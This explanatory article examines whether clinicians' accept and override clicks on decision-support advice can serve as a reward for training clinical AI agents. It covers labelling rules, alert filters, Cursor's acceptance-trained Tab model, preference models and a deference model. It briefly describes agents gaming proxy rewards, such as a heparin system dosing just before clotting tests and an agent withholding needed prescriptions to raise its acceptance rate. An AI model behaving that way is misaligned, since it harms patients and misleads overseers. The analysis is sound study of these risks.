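# Clinician acceptance as a reward signal for decision-support agents

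## Decision support, overrides and rewards: the background

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact, an estimate of risk, or a suggested test, diagnosis or prescription. The clinician still makes the decision and may follow, alter or ignore the advice. Record systems can log these responses, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in the logs because they look like a large, free supply of expert judgments. An agent (here, a program that works from a patient's record and proposes what to do next) could train on those judgments until clinicians accept more of its advice, but it is much less clear that the advice would improve.

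### A recommendation in primary care

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 67-year-old with symptomatic heart failure who is being treated by a primary-care clinician. Guidelines call for an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug first used for diabetes that cuts the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. The European Society of Cardiology has since made these drugs part of the foundational treatment for symptomatic heart failure, regardless of how well the heart pumps, according to Epocrates' *ESC Congress 2026* (2026). The software proposes starting the drug, and the clinician has to respond.

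A clinician may start the drug as proposed. She may also change the plan, say by ordering a kidney test first and starting the drug a week later, which is a modification. Or she may override the recommendation, which means rejecting it or doing something else. The clinician in the example overrides it by prescribing nothing and sending the patient to a cardiologist. Software can record acceptance in two ways. One system counts an acceptance when the clinician carries out the recommendation as given, another when she clicks a button to agree. The two can give different results, because a clinician can click "agree" and never sign the prescription, or dismiss an alert and write the same prescription by hand an hour later.

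Clinicians respond to advice in more varied ways than three buttons can record. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which Sivaraman and colleagues gave intensive-care clinicians AI recommendations for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some ignored the advice, some relied on it, some considered it, and some negotiated with it, which a log would record as a modification.

### How the advice arrives

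Rule-based alerts are the simplest of these tools. A programmer turns a guideline into conditions, and the software shows a message when a patient meets them. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*, a systematic review, summarises a 2022 trial by Ghazi of one such alert. The alert appeared for outpatients whose main heart chamber pumped out 40% or less of its blood at each beat and who were not taking all four recommended classes of heart-failure drug. It displayed the patient's details, flagged that treatment was incomplete and linked to the guideline.

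Developers fit models to past records to produce predictive scores, such as the chance that a patient will develop sepsis or return to hospital. Epic, the largest vendor of electronic health records in the United States, plans to build a model of this sort, Curiosity, into its software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). A score such as a 12% risk of readmission doesn't recommend an action, so clinicians have nothing to accept until the hospital attaches one, such as a phone call to every patient above some threshold.

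Language-model agents propose the action itself. Researchers call this task clinical order generation, which *CAREAgent* (2026) defines as producing concrete, executable recommendations from a patient's records. One commercial version, Oracle Health's agent, listens to the consultation and drafts orders for laboratory tests, scans, prescriptions and referrals for the physician to review and approve, according to *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* in Becker's Hospital Review.

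Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a differently designed tool called AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested it in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. When an officer types in findings, a diagnosis and a plan, a language model checks the entry in the background and shows green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns.

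These designs differ in how much work it takes to refuse. A clinician can dismiss an interrupting alert, but following it takes extra steps. She can approve a drafted order with a click, but declining it means writing something else. Some tools do not interrupt at all. In BETTER CARE-HF, one of the trials in the review *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration*, some clinicians got an alert during the visit and others got a separate message listing their eligible patients. Clinicians may well accept the same advice at different rates depending on how it is presented. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that interface design affects override rates, and a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study.

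Whether the clinician or the software acts first also matters. An officer using AI Consult can enter a plan before the model comments on it, so the record can hold something close to her unaided action, meaning what she would have done without a recommendation. When the software drafts the order first, the record doesn't show the clinician's unaided action.

### Policy, reward and training from feedback

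An agent's policy is the rule that turns a patient's record into a recommendation. A reward is a number that scores the recommendation afterwards. Training adjusts the policy to make recommendations like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is easy to define in Go, where every game ends in a win or a loss, but medicine has no comparable result to score. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in *Reward the Reward Designer* that people have to craft and validate rewards for healthcare, and that this work limits the method more than the choice of algorithm does.

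A designed reward is a proxy for the real goal, and a system can earn the reward without achieving the goal. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) imagine an automated system that doses heparin, a blood thinner, and earns its reward from a clotting test. The system might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test. The results would look good, but the patient's clotting would still be unstable the rest of the time.

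Developers of chatbots had a similar problem and addressed it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers use its predictions as the reward. Singh and colleagues propose treating clinicians' overrides as the same kind of data, with the advantages that the person judging is an expert and that the patient's later health can be observed. Their framework grew out of a live deployment, but they have not yet reported tests of its predictions. The crudest related approach is an acceptance reward, a training signal that is higher when the clinician accepts the agent's recommendation.

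Clinicians' responses are attractive as a reward signal because there would be so many of them. Singh and colleagues give an illustrative estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, and that a group of 50 clinicians would produce at least half a million records in six months. That is 80 to 120 recommendations per clinician every working day, and it is hard to believe that anyone would weigh each one.

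A careless click can do lasting damage if the system is later trained on it. A fixed system keeps its policy until someone deliberately changes it. AI Consult was roughly fixed during the Kenyan trial. It ran on one release of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a version-controlled prompt, so an officer who ignored its advice did not change the advice it gave later. An updated system is retrained on data from its use, either in batches or continuously. The European Union's AI Act, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, partly because of the distinct risks from systems that keep learning.

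Updating creates a feedback loop, because the system's output changes what clinicians do, and their actions become its next training data. Challen and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from patient outcomes and predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly. Doctors who see the prediction offer those patients palliative treatment instead of an attempt at cure. The patients then do badly, which reinforces the prediction in the next round of training. The new data would not expose a mistaken prediction, because nobody tried to cure these patients.

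Challen and colleagues also worry about how models trained on historical practice will handle sudden changes in it. If regulators withdraw a drug, a programmer can edit a rule by hand, but a learned model has no past data on the replacement and may keep recommending what clinicians used to prescribe. Both examples were hypothetical when they appeared in 2019, so they show how a loop could work but not how often one occurs.

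### Four things that can come apart

Suppose the log shows that a clinician accepted a recommendation. It is tempting to read a good deal into that entry, so it helps to keep four properties separate:

- Acceptance: the clinician carried out the recommendation as given, or clicked to agree with it.
- Agreement with usual practice: the recommendation matches what clinicians in that setting ordinarily do.
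- Correctness: a reference standard, such as blinded expert review, judges the recommendation right given what was knowable at the time.
- Patient benefit: the recommendation improved the patient's health, compared with what would have happened without it.

Any two of these can differ. Acceptance differs from usual practice when advice changes a clinician's mind. In Ghazi's trial, 25.7% of patients in the alert group had a class of heart-failure drug added within 30 days, compared with 18.7% under usual care, so the alert evidently led some clinicians to prescribe drugs they would otherwise have left out.

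Usual practice differed from correct practice in the use of SGLT2 inhibitors. *Prescribing trends of SGLT2 inhibitors among HFrEF and HFpEF patients*, a study of US insurance claims from 2013 to 2021, found that fewer than 10% of heart-failure patients without diabetes started one, even though new trials and guidelines supported it. Timing explains some of that gap, since the evidence for these patients arrived only near the end of the period. Still, an agent that recommended the drug for them in late 2021 would have been right, even though most of its users were not prescribing it.

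Usual practice does not always benefit the patient, as with antibiotics for fever. In the control group of the Kenyan trial, 135 of 170 patients with a fever of 38°C or more got an antibiotic, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit is deeply ingrained. An antibiotic does not help a child whose fever comes from a virus.

Clinicians can accept recommendations that are wrong or that make no difference to the patient's care. A busy clinician might approve a drafted SGLT2 inhibitor order for a patient who once had ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that these drugs can provoke, although a reviewer with the same chart would have called the order wrong. If she had already decided to prescribe the drug when the draft appeared, the recommendation contributed nothing, even if she approves it and the patient does well.

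Correctness and benefit are the hardest pair to tell apart in practice. A recommendation can be correct given everything known at the time and still fail because the patient cannot afford the drug. The Kenyan evidence illustrates the difficulty across a whole clinic network. In an earlier study of an almost identical tool, Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, found that clinicians with access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Experts in the later trial likewise rated treatment plans as appropriate more often when officers had the tool (adjusted odds ratio 1.71). Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group, and after adjustment Agweyu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. Failures were rare enough that the trial could have missed a modest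 gain, so better plans may have helped a little, but the quality of the plans alone cannot show whether they did.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight, even following it when it is wrong. Challen and colleagues describe clinicians who accept the machine's guidance and stop looking for evidence that might confirm or refute it, an effect reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal. They add that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. A drafted order gives the clinician a single answer, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has suggested that over-reliance may be more likely when software offers a single answer than when it offers a list, according to JD Supra's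 *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*.

A clinician defers when she accepts a recommendation without checking it against her own judgment. This does the patient no harm if the advice is right. But when she defers, her acceptance gives no information about whether the advice was right, which an agent in training would need.

The opposite failure is ignoring good advice, and the Kenyan trial provides unusually direct evidence of it. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if those 232 cases included all 82 with lower-rated advice, officers disregarded advice that the panel thought sound in at least 150. Red alerts appear only when the model detects something seriously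 wrong with the officer's entry, so the model and the officer disagreed in all these cases, and the proportions may not hold for routine suggestions.

Both failures can appear in the same log, with nothing to distinguish them from good judgment. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who receive the same SGLT2 recommendation. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training believes the evidence but has never started the drug on his own, so he refers the patient to cardiology. A third clinician, also early in her career, accepts, as she does with 95% of the software's recommendations. The log contains two acceptances and one override. If the recommendation had been wrong, the internist would probably have caught it, but the third clinician's acceptance would have looked the same. Anyone training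 an agent on such a log therefore has to ask when acceptances can teach it to give better care.

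## How accept and override clicks become a reward

Before an agent can learn from a click, software has to turn the click into a number and attach it to a particular recommendation for one patient. Developers must make choices such as how long to wait for an order and what to do when the clinician doesn't respond. Two developers could therefore produce quite different rewards from the same day's work in the same clinic.

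### From the screen to the label

Suppose that at 10:04 the software proposes an SGLT2 inhibitor for the same 67-year-old with heart failure and stores the proposal with the patient's data. At 10:05 the clinician clicks a button, and the software stores the click. At 10:40 she signs orders from a different screen. A program then searches the orders and identifies which, if any, correspond to the proposal. A labelling rule turns this sequence into a number, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for anything else. Once there are enough labels, the developers use them to train the agent.

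Singh and colleagues propose storing seven things for every recommendation: the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action she took, her identity, the payment contract her organisation works under, and the patient's outcome weeks or months later. The response and the action have separate fields, so when a clinician rejects a recommendation, the system can also record what she did instead. A clinician may see dozens of recommendations an hour, and Singh and colleagues think that even ten seconds of form-filling for each would be intolerable. They would ask for one or two clicks and have the software find the alternative by linking the rejected recommendation to whatever she later orders for the same patient.

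Linking an alert to a physician's later actions involves a lot of guesswork. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019) traced what physicians did after opening alerts that did not interrupt them. By the end of the next day, physicians had taken some general action in the record after 29 of the 37 alerts that recommended a medication, but had taken a medication-specific action after only 18. A linking rule that accepts general actions would therefore count 78% of these alerts as followed, while one that requires a medication-specific action would count 49%.

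The link between an alert and an order can also fail when the clinician follows the alert. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (2023) describes an emergency department where alerts appear before the doctor confirms an order. If she responds by switching to another drug, the database contains an alert with no order, then a new order with no visible connection to the alert.

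Some systems show alerts passively, with no button to click, so researchers have to infer how clinicians responded. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (2024) did this by checking whether each alert later disappeared, as it would if someone had fixed the prescription. Of 11,428 alerts, 56.1% disappeared. But an alert can also disappear because a doctor stopped the drug for an unrelated reason, and the method would count that as acceptance too.

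Suggestions that get no response also need a label. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a programming tool that suggests code and records a rejection if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer is still reading the suggestion. A clinic would need a much longer limit, because a clinician may reasonably wait days for a blood test before starting a drug.

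### Accepted but not ordered, dismissed but followed

A trial in 15 primary-care clinics shows how much doctors' clicks can differ from their actions. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the chart, and she had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it before continuing. Accepting only moved pre-ticked orders into a basket, where she still had to sign them.

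The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it in 59.6% of cases and deferred it in 14.6%. They put the recommended blood test into the basket 28.2% of the time, but signed only 32.5% of those orders. A developer who counted clicks would therefore get an acceptance rate of 28% for the blood test, and one who counted signatures about 9%. For ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, doctors signed 33% of the orders they had placed to start the drug and 12% of those to change its dose. Samal and colleagues suggest that the doctors accepted the advice and then changed their minds. Some may also have clicked "accept" to get past the alert, because that was quicker than giving a reason to override it.

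Many doctors seem to have followed the advice without using the alert to place their orders. In the alert group, 49.9% of patients got an action in line with the recommendations, compared with 34.6% under usual care, where the alert ran but doctors never saw it. Samal and colleagues infer that the alert influenced doctors who then placed their orders elsewhere in the system. An agent that learned from clicks would have missed much of this success. Matching later orders to the advice would catch more of it, but would also credit the alert with orders that doctors were going to place anyway, and the usual-care group suggests there would be many of these.

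The comments that doctors typed when overriding the alert suggest that not every override is a disagreement. One wrote "done" and another "already discussed". A third complained, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". In 283 cases, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to repeat the blood-pressure measurement, which is sensible before prescribing and may well have led to a prescription. A simple labelling rule would give all of these overrides a 0.

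Even a signed order doesn't guarantee that the clinician meant to follow the advice. One patient wrote to ask about a blood-pressure drug on the visit summary that the patient had never taken, and the doctor replied that ordering it had probably been a misunderstanding. Samal and colleagues found four apparent mistakes of this kind. The label for the same proposed drug can therefore depend on where the developer looks:

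| What the clinician does | Label from the click | Label from signed orders |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "accept" and signs the order | 1 | 1 |
| Clicks "accept" but never signs | 1 | 0 |
| Dismisses the alert, then orders the drug that afternoon | 0 | 1 |
| Dismisses the alert, then orders half the dose | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on the matching rule |
| Dismisses the alert and orders nothing | 0 | 0 |

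Researchers who study alerts know that an accepted alert may not result in an order. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (2025), which concerns an alert for patients at risk of an opioid overdose, calls for a separate count of naloxone orders that clinicians delete after clicking "Accept". *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026) used a looser definition, scoring an alert 1 if it led the clinician to do something substantive, which included opening a set of suggested orders. That may be adequate for measuring whether clinicians engage with alerts, but an agent trained on the same label would be rewarded when a clinician opened the suggested orders, even if they ordered nothing.

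### Filters that hide alerts

The most limited use of these labels is to decide whether to show a piece of advice, without changing the advice itself. Clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts start to dismiss them all, a problem researchers call alert fatigue. A filter uses past responses to predict whether a clinician will ignore or reject the next alert, and hides it if she probably will.

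Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, built a predictor of this kind at a teaching hospital in Taiwan, where software checks prescriptions against patients' diagnoses. They used 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered an alert, each labeled by whether the doctor accepted or rejected the alert. The inputs included the diagnosis, the drug, the hospital department and the identity of the doctor. Their best model, a neural network, had an area under the curve of 0.94, which means it scores a random accepted alert higher than a random rejected one 94% of the time. They split the prescriptions at random into training and test data, so the same doctors could appear in both, and some of the accuracy may come from the model having learned which doctors tend to reject alerts.

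Poly and colleagues tested the model only on past data. They suggest that a live system could hide the alerts a doctor would probably reject, or show them less intrusively, and email her a weekly report of all of them. She could then notice an important alert that the system had hidden, but the patient might already have taken the drug for several days.

Baron, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance*, analysed 60,399 alerts at eight hospitals that advised clinicians to cancel duplicate laboratory tests. Their best model predicted whether clinicians would comply with an area under the curve of 0.82. They estimated that adding it to the alert system could have avoided more than 1,900 alerts while allowing fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests. The model also showed that clinicians were less likely to cancel a test if the patient's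 earlier result had been abnormal. This looks like clinical judgment, since an abnormal result can be a good reason to repeat a test. The original alerts seem to have made too little allowance for this, so the overrides could have helped to improve the advice as well as reduce the number of alerts.

Neither of these filters had run on live patients, but Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) deployed a filter at NYU Langone Health in New York, which they describe in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*. It controlled an alert that reminded primary-care clinicians to offer the shingles vaccine. From January 2017 to March 2019, the system had shown this alert 695,311 times. Clinicians interacted with it 16% of the time and ordered the vaccine 5% of the time.

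The label was positive if the clinician interacted with the alert or ordered the vaccine. Interactions included postponing the alert, overriding it, and noting that the patient had refused, so a positive label did not mean that the clinician agreed with the advice. Every day the system added the previous day's data, retrained the model and hid the alerts with the lowest scores, aiming to hide about half of all alerts. When Chen and colleagues simulated this on past visits, clinicians had ignored 99.77% of the alerts in the bottom half.

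They then ran the filter in alternate weeks for six weeks. It hid 43.67% of 35,315 potential alerts. Clinicians ordered an average of 326.3 vaccines a week with the filter on and 331.3 with it off, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is decent evidence that most of the hidden alerts would have achieved nothing. But each condition lasted only three weeks in total, and weekly orders varied enough that the comparison could have missed a real drop of several per cent.

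Chen and colleagues' model learned which alerts clinicians would ignore, but nobody had judged which patients would benefit from the vaccine, so the labels don't quite support describing the hidden alerts as "low-value". The clinician's own history with the alert counted most in the decision to hide it, and clinicians' interaction rates ranged from 0% to 92%. A patient due for the vaccine could therefore lose the reminder mainly because her doctor tended to ignore such reminders. Chen and colleagues also point out that they could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the alerts the filter hid. The new data would not show whether the filter had hidden the wrong ones.

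### Rewarding the agent for acceptance

A filter can remove advice but can't change it. To change the advice itself, developers can make acceptance the agent's training objective. Write x for the patient's record, r for the recommendation and π for the policy that chooses r given x. Let A be 1 if the clinician accepts and 0 if she doesn't. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

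J(π) = E[A(x, r)]

where E means the average over the patients the agent sees and the recommendations it makes. J is simply the agent's acceptance rate. An algorithm that treats every recommendation as a separate decision, and learns only from the responses to what it showed, is a contextual bandit. A reinforcement learner in the fuller sense looks ahead over a series of recommendations and maximises the average of

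A₁ + γA₂ + γ²A₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later acceptances count for less. Correctness and patient benefit don't appear in either formula. They affect training only to the extent that clinicians accept good advice more often than bad.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its Tab model on a reward of this kind. The model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, mention that GitHub Copilot had used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. They wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing suggestions that users would reject.

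In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects one, and gets 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model does best by making no suggestion when it estimates that p is lower. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

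The training method is a policy gradient. The model varies its suggestions, users respond, and the developers adjust the model's parameters in the direction

∇J = E[R · ∇ log π(r | x)]

where R is the reward and x is now the state of the user's code. In words, a suggestion with a positive reward becomes more likely in similar situations and one with a negative reward becomes less likely, with larger rewards causing larger changes. The calculation needs responses to the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data. It can do this in one and a half to two hours, because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

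Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and people used the editor as much as before, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users mostly gained by seeing fewer unwanted suggestions. Cursor doesn't report any measure of whether the accepted code was better.

This method would be harder to justify in a clinic. When Tab makes no suggestion, the programmer types the line herself. A clinical agent with the same reward would not suggest the SGLT2 inhibitor whenever it expected fewer than one in four clinicians to accept, no matter how much the patient needed the drug (an instance of what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias). Varying the suggestions is also more serious when they are prescriptions, because some patients would get advice that the agent was only trying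 out. And clinical data arrives far more slowly than Tab's.

### Learning from what the clinician did instead

A label of 1 or 0 throws away the most useful part of an override, which is the clinician's alternative. Singh and colleagues want to keep it by treating each response as a comparison between two actions. They use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores and the usual one in RLHF. If the agent recommends r and the clinician does a′ instead, the probability that she prefers a′ is

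P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β[R(x, a′, c) − R(x, r, c)])

Here R is the value of an action for a patient with record x under payment contract c. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability. The number β controls how closely choices follow values, and when it is near zero, choices are close to coin flips. Singh and colleagues let β rise with the clinician's estimated skill, so experts' choices count for more.

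With β set to 1, the clinician picks each action half the time if the two have equal value. She picks her alternative 73% of the time if it is worth one point more, and 88% of the time if it is worth two points more. Training finds the values of R that make the logged choices most likely. The agent can then recommend the action with the highest estimated value.

R depends on the payment contract, which Singh and colleagues include because they think the right action in practice reflects both clinical value and economic context. The same referral to a cardiologist could score well at a clinic paid per visit and badly at one paid for results. So even a perfect estimate of R would not measure patient benefit alone.

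How much the model can learn depends on the response:

- **Reject.** If the system knows what the clinician did instead, it has a complete comparison, with her action ranked above the recommendation. In ordinary RLHF both answers usually come from the model, but a clinician may choose something that the agent would never have proposed. If the system can't find her alternative, it has only half a comparison.
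- **Modify.** The system gets the same ranking, plus a hint that the recommendation was close. It may also learn which way to move. If the agent proposes 10 mg of a drug and the clinician orders 5 mg, the agent should try a lower dose for similar patients.
- **Accept.** The recommendation ranks above a default, meaning whatever would have happened without it. The formula has the same shape, with R(x, r, c) minus the value of the default inside the brackets.

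Singh and colleagues consider modifications the most informative of the three, which seems right for doses. The "direction" of a modification is less clear when a clinician orders a kidney test and starts the drug a week later, since there is no obvious way to subtract one plan from the other. Acceptances have a more basic problem, because the default is what the clinician would have done unaided, and the log often doesn't record it. If the recommendation matched the default, her acceptance wasn't a choice between two options. The developers have to supply the missing default themselves, perhaps by guessing from what similar clinicians do.

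The method also depends on knowing why a clinician overrode the advice. Singh and colleagues propose sorting overrides by their likely cause before training and leaving out those that came from a lack of time or staff. For the first four to eight weeks, while the log is nearly empty, they would use recommendations based on guidelines. They would then update the reward model about once a month.

All of this is still a proposal, and Singh and colleagues have yet to report validation results. They work for Altitude, which runs a platform of this kind, and they argue that companies that start collecting override data early will build a lasting advantage, so they have a commercial interest in such data being seen as valuable. They do disclose that early efforts on the live platform to refine recommendations using clinicians' feedback went wrong, partly because some recommendations gradually disappeared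 when the clinicians overriding them lacked the skills to carry them out. They give no figures for how often this happened and don't explain exactly how the feedback changed the recommendations.

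## What an acceptance says about whether the advice was right

An acceptance reward can teach the agent to be right only if clinicians accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. The size of that difference depends on whether they check the advice, and a simple mathematical model gives the exact relationship.

### A model of one acceptance

Suppose that a share q of the agent's recommendations are correct. In a share d of decisions the clinician defers. In the rest she checks the recommendation against her own judgment, and then accepts correct advice with probability s and wrong advice with probability w. Checking doesn't bring w down to zero, because the clinician may make the same mistake as the agent. This gives

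P(accept | correct) = d + (1 − d)s

P(accept | wrong) = d + (1 − d)w

Both lines start with the same d, because a clinician who defers accepts good and bad advice alike. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly one acceptance indicates that the advice was right. Before the acceptance, the odds that the recommendation is correct are q/(1 − q). Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

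The table uses q = 0.85, s = 0.9 and w = 0.2. These values and all the model inputs below are illustrative, not estimates for a real clinic.

| d | Chance of accepting correct advice | Chance of accepting wrong advice | Ratio | Overall acceptance rate | Chance that accepted advice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 80% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 90% | 0.90 |
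| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 98% | 0.86 |

The agent gives equally good advice in all three rows, but its acceptance rate climbs from 80% to 98% as clinicians check less. Someone who saw only that rate might conclude that the agent had improved. At d = 0.9, about 14 in every 100 accepted recommendations are wrong, compared with 15 in every 100 recommendations overall, so the clinicians have rejected very few of the wrong ones.

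Training depends on the difference between the two acceptance probabilities, because that difference is the average reward the agent gains by replacing wrong advice with right advice. It equals (1 − d)(s − w), which is 0.7 when clinicians check every recommendation and 0.07 when they check one in ten.

Many weak acceptances can together be strong evidence if clinicians respond independently to the same kind of recommendation. The ratios then multiply, so about 20 acceptances at d = 0.9 carry as much information as one from a clinician who always checks. A large clinic group could collect that many. But clinicians who trained together may make the same mistakes, in which case later acceptances add very little to the first.

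Two of the three hypothetical clinicians in Singh and colleagues' example accepted the SGLT2 recommendation, but the internist's acceptance is much stronger evidence that it was correct. The internist checked first, so d = 0, and the acceptance raises the probability of correctness from 0.85 to 0.96. With the other values unchanged, the early-career clinician's 95% acceptance rate corresponds to a d of about 0.76, so her acceptance raises the probability only to 0.87.

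That calculation assumes the quality of the advice is known. A clinician who checked every recommendation would also accept about 95% of them if nearly all were correct and she rarely rejected a correct one. Singh and colleagues concede that their method could detect uncritical acceptance only once data on patient outcomes had accumulated. Until then, it would give the early-career clinician's acceptances the same weight as informed ones.

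### Five reasons for an override

In the model, a clinician overrides advice only after checking it. When she checks, she overrides 80% of wrong advice and 10% of correct advice. An override is therefore eight times as likely when the advice is wrong, and it raises the probability that the advice was wrong from 0.15 to 0.59, regardless of how common deference (d) is. Overrides do become rarer as deference increases, falling from about 20 per 100 recommendations at d = 0 to about 2 per 100 at d = 0.9.

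This makes overrides look like better data than acceptances, but only if clinicians override because they think the advice is wrong. Singh and colleagues divide overrides into five categories, and in most of them the clinician has another reason:

| Category | Example | What it suggests about the advice | What they would update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient reports not taking a prescribed drug, and the chart doesn't record this | The agent lacked a relevant fact | The patient information that the agent receives |
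| Judgment | An experienced internist rejects the SGLT2 inhibitor because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | Someone with the same facts thinks it is wrong | The reward model |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient, so the clinician leaves it until next week | Nothing, since she agrees with it | Neither model; they would leave the case out |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the treatment | Little, since a local rule took priority | The description of the clinic's rules |
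| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient to avoid the risk | Little, since he accepts the evidence | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

Context overrides also make correctness harder to define. A reviewer who had only the chart would call the recommendation correct, but one who had also heard from the patient might not. Anyone setting a reference standard has to decide whether "knowable at the time" includes information that the clinician had but the software lacked.

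The capability category can weaken the inference from override to error the most. Singh and colleagues describe a group in which 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians override the SGLT2 recommendation because they doubt their own skill. In the model, that would lower s from 0.9 to about 0.3. An override would then raise the probability of an error only from 0.15 to 0.17, because clinicians who check would also reject most of the correct advice.

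In another hypothetical example, experienced internists override the recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. The overall rate is 55%, which makes the advice look mediocre. The internists' 15% is a much better guide to whether the drug is right, assuming experience has made them better judges of it.

Clinicians don't normally record which category an override belongs to, so the software has to infer it from patterns across many responses. The scheme also has no categories for acceptances, although their causes can be just as mixed. For example, a clinician might accept only because a protocol requires the drug.

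### When reviewers checked the overrides

Several research groups have studied whether clinicians were right to override medication alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers call appropriate roughly estimates how often overridden alerts were wrong, a probability that is 0.59 in the illustrative values. Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 outpatient alerts, generated by about two million medication orders. They classified 53% of the overrides as appropriate, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*.

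That average covers a wide range, from 12% for recommendations about kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts. Clinicians in that study were probably right when they overrode an allergy alert but probably wrong when they overrode a kidney recommendation. A reward of 0 for every override would correctly discourage the agent from giving the overridden allergy alerts, but it would also discourage kidney recommendations that were probably right.

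Slight and colleagues studied more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings. Clinicians overrode 81% of the warnings for hospital patients and 77% of those for outpatients. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of these overrides appropriate, according to a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2019).

The evidence on drug-interaction warnings is more mixed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 warnings in primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the system already screened out many unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40%. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Even in this group, they judged 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The inappropriate overrides exposed patients to serious risks, including heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

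At another large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. Almost half of the alerts concerned the same two types of blood thinner prescribed together. The lack of a recommendation is weaker evidence than a formal review, but it suggests that many of these alerts were of little use.

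The reviewers looked only at overrides, so none of these figures show how often clinicians accepted a wrong alert. The alerts also came from simple rules that produce many false alarms, while a language-model agent might be right far more often. If q is higher, a larger share of the overrides will be mistakes by the clinician.

### Overriding by habit

If clinicians overrode about 80% of the allergy warnings and were right to do so 96% of the time, at least three-quarters of all the warnings were wrong for the patient. A clinician who dismissed every one unread would usually have been right. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), alert fatigue can then make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also overlook the alerts that could prevent harm.

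The model leaves out this reflex, which is the opposite of deference. Suppose that clinicians dismiss half of all recommendations unread and check the other half, with q, s and w as before. Seeing an override would then raise the probability that the recommendation was wrong from 0.15 to 0.22, compared with 0.59 when every override follows a check.

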